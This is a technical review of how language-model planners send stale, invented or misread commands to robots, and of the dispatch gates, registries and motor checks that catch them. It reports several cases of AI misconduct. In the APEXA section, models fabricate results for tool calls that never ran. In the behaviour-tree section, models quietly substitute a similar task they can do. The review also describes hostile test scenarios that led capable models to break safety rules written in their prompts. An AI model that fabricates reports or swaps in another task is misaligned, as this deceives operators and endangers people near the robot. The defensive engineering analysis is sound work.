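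The age falls only if the model runs more often. If each call begins as soon as the last one ends, the robot executes only L actions from each chunk and the average age becomes (3L − 1)/2 steps. In the same example, that is 2.5 steps, or 125 ms. But this requires a request every 100 ms instead of every 250 ms, which matters when many robots share one server.

Frequent switching can also cause problems because consecutive chunks may disagree. Black and colleagues describe an arm about to pass above an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that passes below it. Jumping from one chunk to the other requires a violent acceleration. Averaging the two is gentler but may steer the arm toward the obstacle.

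### What the corrections recover

Black and colleagues address this with real-time chunking, which holds fixed the actions the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready and has the model fill in the rest so that the movement continues smoothly. They tested it on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match, and added delays of 100 and 200 ms. In 480 trials, throughput (the share of a task completed per unit of time) did not fall with real-time chunking as the delay rose, but it fell steadily when the robot stopped to wait. Averaging the chunks made the arms oscillate so much at either added delay that the robot's protective stop activated.

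These trials are better evidence of smooth movement under delay than of up-to-date commands. At the longest delay, about 16 steps, the robot is committed to 0.32 s of movement before a new image can affect what it does. That did little harm here because shirts and dishes stay where they are unless the robot moves them.

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four corrections on the small model SmolVLA in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The model attempted each of 40 tasks ten times per setting. The table gives approximate success rates without delay and with a delay of 20 control steps (0.4 s at 50 steps a second).

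| Correction | How it works | No delay | 20 steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Switches to each new chunk when it is ready | 61% | 10–12% | None |
| Real-time chunking | Fits the new chunk to actions already fixed | 75% | 20% | Calls take 16% longer |
| Real-time chunking learned in training | Model practises with simulated delays | 57–60% | 25–33% | Extra training |
| VLASH, trained for long delays | Model receives the robot's expected position at the start of the chunk | 57–61% | 55–56% | Extra training and a position forecast |
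| A2C2 | A small second network adjusts every action using the newest image | 70% | 58% | Extra training and about 7 ms per action |

VLASH's result is an upper bound, because the test gave it true future positions from recorded demonstrations, which a real robot would not have. VLASH also updates only the robot's own position, not the image. That is enough in LIBERO, where nothing else moves, but the old image would not show a person who had since stepped into the way. A2C2 is the only one of the four that adds new information to a chunk already under way. In Kinetix, a simulator with throwing, catching and balancing, it still solved over 90% of tasks at a delay of eight steps, while the uncorrected model solved fewer than 40%.

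It is unclear why real-time chunking remained effective on Black and colleagues' robot at 16 steps but lost most of its benefit in Agouzoul's simulation. The two studies used different models, and the robot could retry after a mistake in all but one of its tasks, which may have hidden some errors.

A delay of 20 steps is not extreme. SmolVLA took 405 ms per chunk on an older graphics card, the RTX 3090. Agouzoul lists shorter delays for the model π0, from 3 ms on a data-centre processor to 273 ms with a slow cloud connection, but these are calculated estimates and some look optimistic. For example, Agouzoul lists 31 ms for an RTX 4090, but Black and colleagues report that the first stage of the computation alone takes 46 ms on that card. Agouzoul kept the delay constant within each test, whereas on a real network it varies from one call to the next.

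### A slow model that guides a fast one

In a two-speed policy, only the slow part falls behind. A large model interprets the scene slowly, while a small, fast network or planner acts on the large model's latest output and fresh sensor data. Figure's first Helix worked this way, and at the rates Figure gave, each output of the reasoning part served 22 to 29 steps of the motor policy. *RAVEL* (2026) applies a similar split inside a vision-language-action model. Such a model normally has to encode the image and then refine the actions in several rounds before the first action is ready. RAVEL keeps refining the pending actions while the slow image encoding updates separately.

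The guidance still goes out of date, so the fast part needs a rule for how much weight to give it. In Peng and colleagues' pavement robot, a planner proposes and scores a new set of paths from current sensor data 5 to 20 times a second. Meanwhile, the vision-language model receives a picture with numbered paths drawn on it and picks one. Those paths are out of date by the time its answer arrives, so the software shifts the chosen path to allow for the robot's movement since the picture was taken. It then adjusts the scores of the current paths according to how closely they resemble the chosen one, multiplying the adjustment by exp(−t/τ), where t is the age of the advice and τ is a constant of 3 to 5 s. With τ at 4 s, advice has about half its original weight after 2.7 s and 14% after 8 s.

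In simulation, a robot that kept following the model's last choice did badly once the delay exceeded 2 s. With the fading adjustment, the success rate stayed above 80% at delays of up to 5 s. This works because the reason for a choice, such as staying off the grass, often still applies when the chosen path is no longer usable.

But some advice becomes out of date suddenly. Advice to give way to a cyclist no longer applies once she has passed, and a weight that depends only on time can't reflect that. Even fresh advice doesn't always help. In difficult scenes, the best model's chosen path was on average 1.16 m from the one a human driver took, compared with 1.64 m for the planner's own choice, but on routine stretches the planner did better alone.

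### Planning ahead of events

TypeGo reduces waiting by having the model plan steps before the robot needs them. For example, while the robot is standing up, the model may already have queued commands to search for an apple and then approach it if it is visible. Planning ahead cut the average wait between skills to 0.62 s, half that of the step-by-step planner, but used about three times as many tokens.

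Each queued step relies on a prediction about a future situation, and that prediction can be out of date by the time the step runs. If the current skill is a search that lasts 20 seconds, the next step is based on what the robot observed before the search began. TypeGo therefore attaches a condition to each step and checks it just before the step runs, so the robot approaches the apple only if it can see one at that moment. The check covers only the conditions the model included, so the robot could still approach a visible apple when a child is standing in front of it. Some conditions are written in ordinary language, and evaluating them may require another call to a model, which brings back part of the delay.

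TypeGo's quick first action is a more speculative guess, since it often differs from the eventual plan. A wrong guess does little harm when a dog-sized robot turns its head the wrong way. It would do more harm if an arm began to pour, so a designer who copies the idea would be wise to allow only first actions that the robot can undo.

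## Why the control layer accepts the command

A controller that carries out a phantom command is usually working as designed. It brings the wheels or joints to the latest setpoint, which is a target speed or position. The setpoints for a trip to an invented storeroom look just like those for a trip to a real kitchen. The request, the plan and the camera image would show the difference, but the controller receives none of them.

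### What a velocity message contains

Many ROS robots receive speed commands as Twist messages. Each message contains two vectors of three numbers, one for straight-line movement and one for rotation. *Twist.h* (2025), from the CARLA driving simulator, has the same two vectors. ROS's *diff_drive_controller*, which drives robots with powered wheels on the left and right, uses only two of the six numbers.

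| Field | Movement | What this controller does with it |
|---|---|---|
| linear.x | Forward or backward | Uses it |
| linear.y | Sideways | Ignores it |
| linear.z | Up or down | Ignores it |
| angular.x | Roll | Ignores it |
| angular.y | Pitch | Ignores it |
| angular.z | Turn left or right | Uses it |

The code of the same controller in ROS 1, the older generation of the software, shows how little it checks. When a Twist arrives, the controller discards it if either speed is infinite or not a number. Otherwise, it stores the two speeds in place of the previous ones. On each pass through the control loop, it cuts any speed or acceleration above the configured limits and works out how fast each wheel should turn:

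left wheel = (v − ωd/2) / r

right wheel = (v + ωd/2) / r

Here v is the forward speed, ω the turning rate, d the distance between the wheels and r their radius. At 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s, with wheels 0.4 m apart and 0.1 m in radius, the left wheel turns at 4 rad/s and the right one at 6 rad/s, whether or not the destination exists.

The controller also has no direct way to report that the robot cannot follow a command. The forum thread *Is "Twist" (still) a good velocity command interface* opens with the complaint that a program can send sideways speeds to a robot that cannot move sideways, and the receiver cannot report the problem. Suppose a planner sends 0.3 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s to the left to pass a box diagonally. A two-wheeled robot ignores the second number and drives straight at the box.

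The same value can mean different things to different receivers. According to the thread, some developers of robots that steer like cars put a steering angle in the field meant for a turning rate. *Twist Stamped for Velocity Commands in NAV2*, a post by a developer of the ROS 2 navigation software Nav2, gives an example for the drone autopilot ArduPilot in which "not a number" marks the axes the autopilot should manage itself. The ROS 1 wheel controller would treat that value as a fault.

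Other contributors to the thread defended Twist because a common format lets any planner, joystick or speed limiter work with almost any robot. That is a good reason to keep the message simple. Even if it named a destination, a wheel controller would need a map to use the name.

### What a timestamp adds

ROS's *TwistStamped* message adds a header to the same six numbers. According to ROS's *Header* definition, the header contains a time and the name of a coordinate frame, such as the robot's body or the map. The message still lacks most of what a receiver would need to recognise a phantom command.

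| Missing from Twist | Consequence | Does TwistStamped supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the observation | The receiver cannot work out the command age | Only if the sender uses that time as the stamp |
| Version of the plan | A late command from a replaced plan looks current | No |
| Request it serves | A command for a cancelled goal looks wanted | No |
| Evidence that the target exists | A trip to an invented place looks like any other | No |

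The ROS 1 version of the header, *std_msgs/Header.msg*, also had a sequence number. It counted messages, which could help a receiver notice missing or reordered ones, but it did not identify the plan a message came from.

The header definition does not specify which event the timestamp refers to. A navigation program may compute a new speed 20 times a second and stamp each message with the current time, even if the robot is still driving to a goal that the reasoning layer set ten minutes ago. The timestamp then does not show how old the goal is.

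Stamps are more useful against network delay, the problem ROS developers introduced them to address. ROS's *Class TwistSubscriber* gives the example of a drone whose onboard computer sends speeds to a separate autopilot. If the autopilot does not detect a long delay, the drone may become unstable or crash. Nav2 at first left stamped commands off so existing robots would keep working, and later made them the default.

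A stamp can also get lost or become misleading on the way. ROS's *twist_stamper*, a small program, adds headers to messages from older software. A plain Twist contains no time, so the new stamp cannot show when the sender made its observation. If a Twist waits two seconds in a Wi-Fi queue and *twist_stamper* stamps it on arrival, it looks new. A companion program removes headers for receivers that expect a plain Twist. The Nav2 post warns developers against both dropping timestamps and adding invalid ones. The ROS 2 wheel controller can also take its input directly from another controller, as two numbers with no timestamp.

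### Names that used to be valid

A task executive is the program that passes a plan's steps to the robot's skills. When an older executive received goto(kitchen), it looked up the kitchen's coordinates and sent them to navigation. A classical planner chooses only from a fixed list of places, so the executive's programmer had little reason to handle a failed lookup.

A language model used as the planner may send the executive goto(storeroom) in a building that has no storeroom. The result depends on how the programmer handled an unknown location, which was not supposed to occur. If the lookup stops with an error, no phantom command results. If it returns a default position of (0, 0), the robot drives to the origin of its map. If the skill accepts coordinates directly from the model, there is no lookup that could catch the mistake.

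Developers often try to restore the fixed list by adding a rule to the prompt, such as "use only the places below". The rule makes a valid name more likely but does not prevent an invalid one. Feng and colleagues point out that text-based safeguards alone do not verify that an action respects the limits of the robot and its surroundings. If the prompt sets a maximum of 0.5 m/s and the model writes drive(1.5), a parser that checks only that the argument is a number will pass the command on.

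The same weakness can arise even when the prompt describes every skill carefully. *GhostShell* gives the model the name of each function, the type of each argument and the permitted values. Its software then matches the model's output to a function and converts the arguments to the required types. "1.5" converts to a number even if it exceeds the permitted maximum, so the limit has to be enforced separately, for example inside the function.

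### Checked once, executed later

Some systems do validate a plan, but only when it arrives. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cube, carry it through a doorway and put it on a table:

- At 0 s, the software checks the plan against the latest laser scan and camera image. The doorway is clear, the table is empty, and the plan passes.
- At 8 s, while the arm is still picking up the cube, somebody puts a glass on the table.
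- At 30 s, the robot reaches the table and starts the last step, because the software still lists the plan as valid.

If somebody had parked a trolley in the doorway instead, the navigation software would probably have detected it and stopped. An arm controller that follows a list of joint angles has no such protection, so the cube may knock over the glass.

In computer security, this is called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. For example, a program checks that a user may write to a file, an attacker swaps the file, and the program writes to the wrong one. Programmers can sometimes close the gap by combining the check and the write into one operation that nothing can interrupt. That does not work in a shared room, because the software can't stop people from putting things on the table. The robot has to check again just before the step and, if the step is long, while carrying it out.

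*Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that ROS largely leaves each application to decide when a module runs and which data it uses. Those decisions end up scattered across queues, shared variables and functions that run when a message arrives. Zhao and colleagues say careful engineers can get the timing right in ROS 2, but have to do so case by case. Their system makes developers state the timing rules for each connection.

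According to Ma and colleagues, perception, planning and control software also rarely pass on uncertainty explicitly, so robots often act decisively on doubtful information. A detector may report a cup with only 55% confidence, but once the planner has turned the detection into a coordinate, the arm moves as if the cup were certainly there.

### Text mistaken for a command

A robot can also receive a phantom command when the model has reasoned correctly. Suppose a translator program searches the model's reply for text that looks like a skill call. The model writes, "I will not call drive_forward(2), because there is a step ahead." The translator finds drive_forward(2), which is a real skill with a valid argument, and the robot drives two metres towards the step. A program that only matches patterns cannot distinguish a skill call from a sentence that mentions one.

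GhostShell reduces this risk by marking calls with XML tags, which are rare in ordinary sentences. It also provides codes for writing the tag characters as plain text, but the model has to use them whenever it quotes a call. If it doesn't, the parser will treat the quotation as an instruction.

Many models can instead return function calls separately from their text, which avoids the confusion. GhostShell's developers compared the two methods in 15 trials each. The robot completed all 15 with tags in the text but only six with separate calls, which were worse at coordinating speech with movement. The test was small and the developers were evaluating their own system, but the result shows why a designer might accept the risk of mixing text and commands.

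A robot may also start moving before the model finishes a reply that warns against the movement. GhostShell passes on each call as soon as its tag is complete, and it runs calls for different parts of the body in parallel. If a model writes a call to walk forward, then one to look down, and then a warning about a staircase, the robot may already be walking while its head turns. A later call could stop the robot, but perhaps not before it reaches the stairs.

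Software can check each call in a streamed reply, but it cannot check the whole plan before the robot first moves because the model is still writing it. Some GhostShell calls start an action with an opening tag and end it with a closing tag. If the connection fails between the two tags, the software needs another rule for ending the action.

GhostShell left reasoning models out of its tests because they take too long to begin answering. The best model tested scored 0.83 on 30 tasks, where 1 would mean that its calls matched the reference answers perfectly. The score measures similarity, so it doesn't mean that 17% of the calls were wrong. But the outputs differed from the reference answers in places, and a robot that acts on a streamed reply would start on a wrong call before the model could revise it.

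### Several senders, or none

More than one program can publish speeds on /cmd_vel, and by default the ROS 1 wheel controller accepts commands from all of them but stores only the latest. Suppose the navigation program detects a person and sends 0 m/s commands 20 times a second, while another program, still following an old instruction from the reasoning layer, sends 0.4 m/s commands at the same rate. The stored speed keeps switching between the two, and the robot may creep towards the person.

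An optional setting makes the controller refuse commands and brake when it detects more than one publisher. This catches the conflict but does not show which program should control the robot. The Twist thread mentions tools that choose between sources, such as a joystick and a planner, according to set rules. These tools resolve the conflict, but if the program with priority is following the old instruction, they will pass on its commands.

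A controller needs a setpoint on every pass through its loop, so it reuses the last one until a new message arrives. If messages stop, the ROS 1 wheel controller does this for up to half a second by default and then brakes. Without that time limit, a robot that lost its connection while driving at 0.4 m/s would keep driving. For an arm, though, holding the last position when messages stop is usually safer than going limp and dropping the load.

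### What speed limits and timeouts cover

The ROS 2 wheel controller can limit speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), and it stops the robot if commands cease. These features protect against excessive speeds and lost connections, but a phantom command often involves neither.

Suppose the reasoning layer invents coordinates for a storeroom, sends them to the navigation program and then crashes. The navigation program finds a path and sends a new 0.5 m/s speed command every 50 ms. Each command is within the speed limit and arrives before the timeout, so the robot could drive 60 m in two minutes without triggering either protection. The timeout misses the failure because it monitors the connection between navigation and the wheel controller, and the failure occurred between the reasoning layer and navigation.

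A speed limit can also hide an invented number. If the model writes 50 m/s and the program above the controller passes it on, a controller with a limit of 1 m/s drives the robot at 1 m/s instead of refusing the command. The impossible value should have warned somebody that the command was wrong, but after clipping it looks like an ordinary instruction to go at full speed. Checking the value before the controller clips it would preserve the warning.

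The limits are still worth having. A slower robot is less likely to injure somebody, and a timeout stops a robot whose navigation program has crashed. A timeout measured from a correct timestamp can also catch messages delayed by a bad network. But a series of individually safe commands can still take the robot to a staircase. Ma and colleagues warn more generally that actions which are safe one at a time can add up to an unsafe movement.

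### Tracing an accident to a command

Accidents with different causes can look alike from outside. In their survey, Ma and colleagues mention fatal failures of self-driving vehicles whose software misclassified pedestrians, and robot arms that damaged equipment or nearly injured people after misreading instructions such as "clear the area". A misread instruction resembles a phantom command, but they do not attribute these cases to stale or invented planner output.

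To make that attribution, an investigator would need to know what the planner observed, when it observed it and which request it was serving. A recording of Twist messages shows only the speeds the robot received. The recorder can add the time each message arrived, but not the time of the observation. A recording of stamped messages is somewhat better, provided no program has replaced the stamps.

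According to Zhao and colleagues, replaying a run exactly requires a log of the inputs each module used, the times at which it ran and released its results, and any output that involved chance, such as a language model's reply. Few robots are likely to keep such a log unless their developers planned for it. A small number of accidents officially attributed to phantom commands would therefore be weak evidence that such commands are rare.

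## Checking skills, arguments and robot state before dispatch

The control layer cannot recognise a phantom command, so other software has to catch it earlier, while the user's request, the names in the plan and the robot's state are still available. The last good time to do this is at dispatch, just before a skill starts, when a dispatch gate accepts or refuses each command. The gate is ordinary code that doesn't use a language model, so the same command in the same situation always gets the same decision, and nothing the reasoning layer writes can change the rules.

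### Six checks in order

In *Physical Agentic AI*, a language model directs a group of robots. Roughly, a gate runs a series of checks on each command and refuses it at the first check that fails.

1. The skill exists on the robot that has to perform it.
2. The arguments are valid. Every name is on the list of known objects or places, and every number is within its permitted range.
3. The arguments match the request. If the user named an object or a destination, the command does not replace it with another.
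4. The step is the next one the workflow allows. For example, a robot that carries goods may not leave before another robot has loaded it.
5. The preconditions hold now. For example, the robot is available and its gripper is empty.
6. Any value that the robots had to find out during the task, such as the position of an object, comes from their stored state and not from the model's text.

If the command passes, the gate starts the skill and crosses the step off the plan, so the software cannot silently repeat it.

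The last check matters most when one robot depends on another. In one of the paper's tasks, a drone looks for an injured person and a rover then drives to them. Nobody knows the person's position when the model writes the plan, so the model writes navigate_to(target="victim"), and the gate replaces "victim" with the coordinates that the drone has published. If there are no coordinates, or they are not finite numbers, the rover stays where it is. A wrong but finite position would still pass, and so would an old one unless the gate also checks its age.

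Before the first step starts, the software also checks the whole plan for unknown names and steps in the wrong order, and gives the planner one chance to correct it. Otherwise, a robot might pick up a cube and only then find that it has nowhere to take it. The check at dispatch is still needed because the situation may change while the robot works through the plan.

### Three commands at the gate

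Suppose a user tells a robot with one arm, "Put the red cube on the workbench in the workshop." A correct plan is pick(red_cube), navigate_to(workshop), place(red_cube, workbench). The table shows how the gate handles three commands. The pick command is valid. The navigate_to command is fabricated, because the model has replaced the workshop with reception. The place command is stale, because the cube slipped out of the gripper on the way.

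| Check | pick(red_cube) | navigate_to(reception) | place(red_cube, workbench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments valid | Yes, the cube is a known object | Yes, reception is a known place | Yes, both names are known |
| Match the request | Yes | No, the user said "workshop" | Yes |
| Next step allowed | Yes, it is the first step | Not reached | Yes, the robot has arrived |
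| Preconditions hold | Yes, the gripper is empty | Not reached | No, the robot is not holding the cube |
| Run-time values | Position from the latest detection | Not reached | Not reached |
| Result | Start the skill | Refuse | Refuse |

A lookup of names would have passed all three, since every skill, object and place in them is real.

*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) shows that a gate that checks only names and form can accept a plan for the wrong task. In the system it describes, a coding agent fetches a list of skills and permitted control structures from the robot, then writes a behaviour tree. The robot's software validates the tree before running it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a valid tree at the first attempt in at least 98% of simulated tasks. But when ten requests needed abilities the robot didn't have, Sonnet and the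 smaller Gemma 4 31B declined only five to seven of them. In most other cases, they submitted a valid tree for a similar task. For example, "Call the elevator" became a plan to drive somewhere and wait.

Plans can also pass this kind of validation and then fail because of the robot's state. In 60 simulated tasks without ready-made templates, 22 of Gemma's trees passed validation but failed while running. A typical error was trying to grasp an object while already holding one, which a precondition check at dispatch would catch.

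Comparing the command with the user's request is the hardest check to write. The gate can't refuse every place the user didn't name, because the robot may have to drive to a table to fetch the cube. It has to identify "workshop" as the destination. If a language model extracts the destination from the sentence, the check can repeat the planner's mistake. If the user says only "put it away", there is no destination to compare. In *Physical Agentic AI*, the rule caught the helipad substitution, but that is the only such case the paper describes.

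### Separating knowledge from enforcement

A robot with a gate usually also has a better prompt, so it can be hard to tell which prevents errors. *Physical Agentic AI* varied the gate and the prompt separately in a simulator with a drone and a rover. The planner was GPT-5.4 mini throughout, and the robots had six skills between them.

Of the 20 missions, 12 were ordinary and eight contained a deliberate fault. In four of the faulty missions, a robot was unavailable. In two, the user asked for a destination outside the permitted area. In one, the drone found the person but published a corrupted position, and in the last, it missed the person.

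The four conditions differed in what the prompt contained and whether the gate was on:

| Measure | No skill list | Skill list | Skill list and workflow rules | Same prompt, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a real skill and valid arguments | 51% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Plans that could run as written | 25% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False dispatch | 53% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| Faulty missions blocked | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
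| Average planning time | 1.4 s | 1.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s |

Adding the workflow rules to the skill list did not reduce false dispatch further. The last two conditions used the same prompt, so the fall from 23% to zero came from enforcement. The gated condition also let the planner try again, but this did not make any faulty mission succeed because none had a feasible solution.

With the full prompt but no gate, the software dispatched all eight faulty steps, and six of them moved a robot. It sent commands to unavailable robots, and a rover heading outside the permitted area kept going until the mission's 300-second time limit. The other two steps moved no robot only because the navigation software rejected their goals as malformed. By elimination, these seem to be the two missions in which the drone's report was corrupted or missing. This fits poorly with the paper's statement that the model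 replaced the corrupted position with a plausible one, since a plausible coordinate would not have been malformed.

A language model may write a different plan each time, so some of the difference between conditions could be luck. To rule this out, the team had the planner write one plan per mission for a second crew, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, and ran the same plans with and without the gate. The gate reduced false dispatches from 9 of 35 steps to none. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper because only the gate changed.

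### What the 23% refers to

The 23% false dispatch rate reported for the conditions without a gate must be a share of all planned steps, although the paper's text calls it a share of faulty steps. Nothing in those conditions could refuse a step, so the share of faulty steps dispatched would have to be near 100%. The same-plan test confirms this, since 9 of its 35 steps is 25.7%, the false dispatch rate the paper reports. In the simulation, the published confidence interval of 14 to 37% fits about 11 false dispatches in 47 steps. That is more than the eight injected faults, probably because the software sent several commands to an unavailable robot.

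Roughly a quarter of all steps were faulty, and the software dispatched all the faulty ones. That rate depends on the tests, which injected faults into 40% of missions, so it doesn't show how often a robot in ordinary use would receive a phantom command.

In the simulation, 18 of the 20 plans could run as written once the planner had the skill list. The other two were for the missions in which the user asked for a place outside the permitted area, and the planner copied the destination. Those were arguably bad requests, not phantom commands. In the 12 ordinary missions, the planner with the skill list apparently made no mistakes for the gate to catch. The simulation mainly shows that a gate stops commands to unavailable robots and commands that rest on missing data.

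The second crew gave the planner more chances to make mistakes. In 3 of 20 missions, the planner proposed something that would have broken the workflow rules, even though those rules were in the prompt.

### How far the result reaches

Blocking eight faults out of eight sounds conclusive, but the sample is small. The paper gives a 95% interval of 68 to 100%. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of this kind of interval (a Wilson interval) is

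n / (n + 3.84)

which is 8 / 11.84 ≈ 68% for eight trials. The team would have needed 73 blocked faults in a row to raise the lower end to 95%. Even that would assume that the faults were a random sample of those a robot meets. Here, the people who wrote the rules also chose the faults, and a deterministic gate is bound to catch a fault that one of its rules describes.

The tests on the second crew used mocked adapters, which are programs that accept the same calls as the robots but move nothing. They show that the gate's logic works with another set of skills, but they can't reveal a late sensor reading or a skill that wrongly reports success. The only trials on real hardware were two deliveries of a red cube. In the first, the person stood near the table and the humanoid handed over the cube. The person was farther away in the second, and the humanoid loaded the cube onto the four-legged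 robot, which the gate held back until loading had finished. Both were normal deliveries, and the paper reports no statistical conclusion from them.

The gate also catches only the problems its rules cover. If no rule covers obstacles on the workbench, the gate will let the arm put the cube down on top of a glass. It updates its record of the robots' state from the results the skills return, so a false result can make later checks wrong.

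Some facts needed to judge whether a robot will act safely do not exist yet at dispatch. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary information arrives in stages. In their example, a care robot must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Software can compare the plan with the caregiver's instructions before the robot has observed anything, but it needs current information about the building to find out that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure. It can check whether the robot stays within its speed limit in a dim corridor only while the robot is driving.

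A dispatch gate with access to the request and the robot's state can cover the first two stages, so the argument doesn't count against having one, but it does mean that something else has to monitor the movement after the skill starts. Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026), in *BT-Agent*, build part of this monitoring into the skills. Each skill is a fixed behaviour tree that checks its preconditions before it starts, then rechecks other conditions, called guards, on every pass through the tree. In nine interruptions on a moving Spot robot, the commanded speed reached zero a median of 19 ms after the software accepted the interruption. When the model then chose another action, it took more than three seconds.

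### Keeping the skill list current

A gate that relies on a fixed list of skills will still accept a `pick` command after the program behind the arm has crashed. *ros2_lingua* addresses this with live registration, in which each program on the robot registers its capabilities when it starts. Each entry gives the capability's name, parameters, preconditions and effects, and the ROS action or service that performs it. The language model receives the current list, and the software checks the model's output against the same list before dispatch.

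Since each entry includes preconditions and effects, the software can also repair some plans. If a humanoid has to walk to a table but is not yet balanced, the planner searches for a capability whose effect is "balanced" and inserts it before the walk. This is the backward search that classical planners use, so the model doesn't have to include the balancing step in its plan.

The registry compares names strictly. In the same forum discussion, another developer said small local models had copied a placeholder device name from the examples in his prompt. His software rejected the name instead of substituting the most similar real one. *ros2_lingua* also rejects names it doesn't recognize, which is sensible because guessing the nearest match would turn an obvious error into a plausible one.

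A registered capability may still be unusable. If an emergency stop locks the wheels while the navigation program is running, the navigation capability stays on the list, and the software detects the problem only when the skill fails. *ros2_lingua* acknowledges this and proposes publishing the state of the safety system as a precondition called safety_ok. That seems better than removing the capability, because it would show the planner that the stop is active, whereas removal would suggest that the robot has no wheels.

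He also disclosed that the dispatcher had been reporting success in a "demo mode" when the program it needed was unavailable, and that he was changing this. This behavior is dangerous because it records steps as completed when they never ran, and a later precondition check may rely on that record. The project has one contributor, who had tested it only on a mock robot and had not yet measured how many invented commands it stops.

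### Checks next to the motors

APEXA has its checks closer to the hardware. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe software that lets scientists at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois, analyse data by typing requests. It can also move the motors that position equipment in the beam. Before any motor command, the program that controls the motors checks five things:

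- the target is within the configured limits;
- the limit switches allow the move;
- the move does not exceed half of the motor's full travel;
- the speed is permitted;
- a continuous movement has a maximum duration.

The team wrote 50 scenarios designed to provoke a dangerous move and ran them on a simulated motor controller with four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command when the five checks were in code, but 15 did when the rules were only in a prompt of about 700 tokens. Of those 15, nine involved oversized moves and four had targets out of range.

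The zero is unsurprising, since code that refuses every move beyond a limit will also refuse those moves in a test. The 15 failures are more informative because they show that capable models broke explicit written rules in 7.5% of attempts. But the scenarios were deliberately hostile, so this is not the rate to expect with cooperative users.

APEXA's motor checks and a capability registry catch largely different errors. The registry rejects a call to a motor that doesn't exist, but unless its schema includes a position range, it accepts a dangerous position for a real motor. The motor checks reject the dangerous position but would accept a safe move to the wrong sample. A robot needs both kinds of check, but neither compares the command with the request.

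APEXA, Tripathi and colleagues' system, also has a guard against invented results. The gateway between the model and the tools sometimes dropped a call without reporting an error. When this happened during a request to compare two calibrations, models wrote complete reports, with tables and file sizes, for commands that had never run. The guard checks the model's reply against a record of the tools that ran. If the reply contains a tool call but nothing ran in that turn, the guard withholds the reply and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing was executed.

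In another case, APEXA needed a file describing a crystal's structure but could not download it. No tool had returned a path to such a file, so the software reported it missing and did not start the analysis. Reading the injured person's position from the drone's published data follows the same principle, which a robot could also apply to its planner's progress reports.

The guard Tripathi and colleagues describe looks for a written tool call with no matching execution, so it might miss a report that never mentions a call. They also warn that a tool can run without producing a correct answer. Some fitting programs report success while returning a value close to their starting value. Similarly, a robot's grasp skill can close the gripper on nothing and return "done".

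### Writing and maintaining the rules

Somebody has to write every rule in a dispatch gate. This is manageable with six skills and four workflows, as in the drone and rover tests. The number of preconditions grows with the number of skills, and the number of ordering rules can grow faster because they concern combinations of skills and sometimes of robots. *Physical Agentic AI* leaves open how far handwritten rules can scale. Hübel and colleagues likewise note that for every new ability, someone has to write the skill and fit it to the particular robot.

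The rules can also go out of date. Suppose a new gripper can hold two cubes, but the gate still requires an empty gripper before each pick. The gate will then block a second pick that the robot could make. If a new gripper is weaker than the old one and nobody lowers the weight limit, the gate will accept objects that the robot then drops.

*Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes this problem in a customer-service assistant at the website company Wix. A gate hides skills that can't run for a particular customer. For example, the model never receives the skill for connecting a domain if the customer's plan doesn't include it. The developers based the gate's rules on the conditions under which each skill already stops itself. The paper lists three ways the gate can still go wrong: a developer changes the skill but not the gate, the two use data from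 different times, or another system changes the meaning of a field. Its remedy is to treat each rule as part of its skill and test the two together before every release.

The same method would suit robots, whose skills often contain such stopping conditions. *Physical Agentic AI* prevents a related mismatch, between the rules in the planner's prompt and the rules the gate enforces, by generating both from one specification.

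Hiding unusable skills from the model can reduce bad commands. *OpenGo*, the robotic dog software, filters its skills by the current scene before the model chooses. Ashkenazi and colleagues replayed 1,000 conversations that each contained a relevant but blocked skill, this time showing the model all ten skills, and the model chose a blocked one in 78 of them. But they stress that hiding a skill doesn't replace the check at execution.

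### When the gate refuses a good command

A gate can refuse valid commands. The model may use a synonym for a listed name, or a slow gripper sensor may still report "empty" when the robot is already holding the cube. *Physical Agentic AI* had no false refusals in its 12 ordinary simulated missions, but the same kind of interval as above allows a true rate of up to 24% of missions.

The best figures come from airline bookings. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four gates in front of tools that would otherwise carry out any well-formed request, even one that broke the airline's rules. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Almost all of the gain came from one gate, which checked whether a booking could be cancelled and was right all 161 times it refused. Another gate was right in only 5% of its refusals,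 which the team would have missed if it had looked only at the overall improvement. A robot developer could also examine each gate separately by logging every refusal with the rule that triggered it.

The gates also helped little where the tools already enforced their own rules. If a robot's navigation skill refuses unknown places, a second check for them adds maintenance work but little benefit.

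Developers also have to decide what happens if the gate fails or can't read the robot's state. Reddy and colleagues let the command through in that case, to avoid blocking legitimate bookings. For most robot movements, refusing is the better default, since a robot that stays put usually does less harm than one that acts on unknown data. But commands that bring the robot to a safe state need fewer preconditions than the rest. For example, if a drone's gate refuses land() because a sensor has stopped responding, the drone will stay in the air until its battery runs out.

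### Telling the planner why

After a refusal, the planner can try something else only if it learns that the command failed. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested how much to tell the planner, using older models on 100 household tasks in seven simulated homes. When an action violated a precondition, the software asked the model for a corrective action. The table shows how the results changed with the content of the message. In the first row, the software gave no feedback and tried the model's next most likely actions.

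| Message to the planner | Plans that could run | Plans people judged correct | Corrections per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 38.9% | 7.67 |
| The task failed | 97.6% | 41.1% | 1.08 |
| The robot cannot do this action with this object | 97.9% | 42.2% | 0.93 |
| The precondition that failed | 98.3% | 42.6% | 0.72 |

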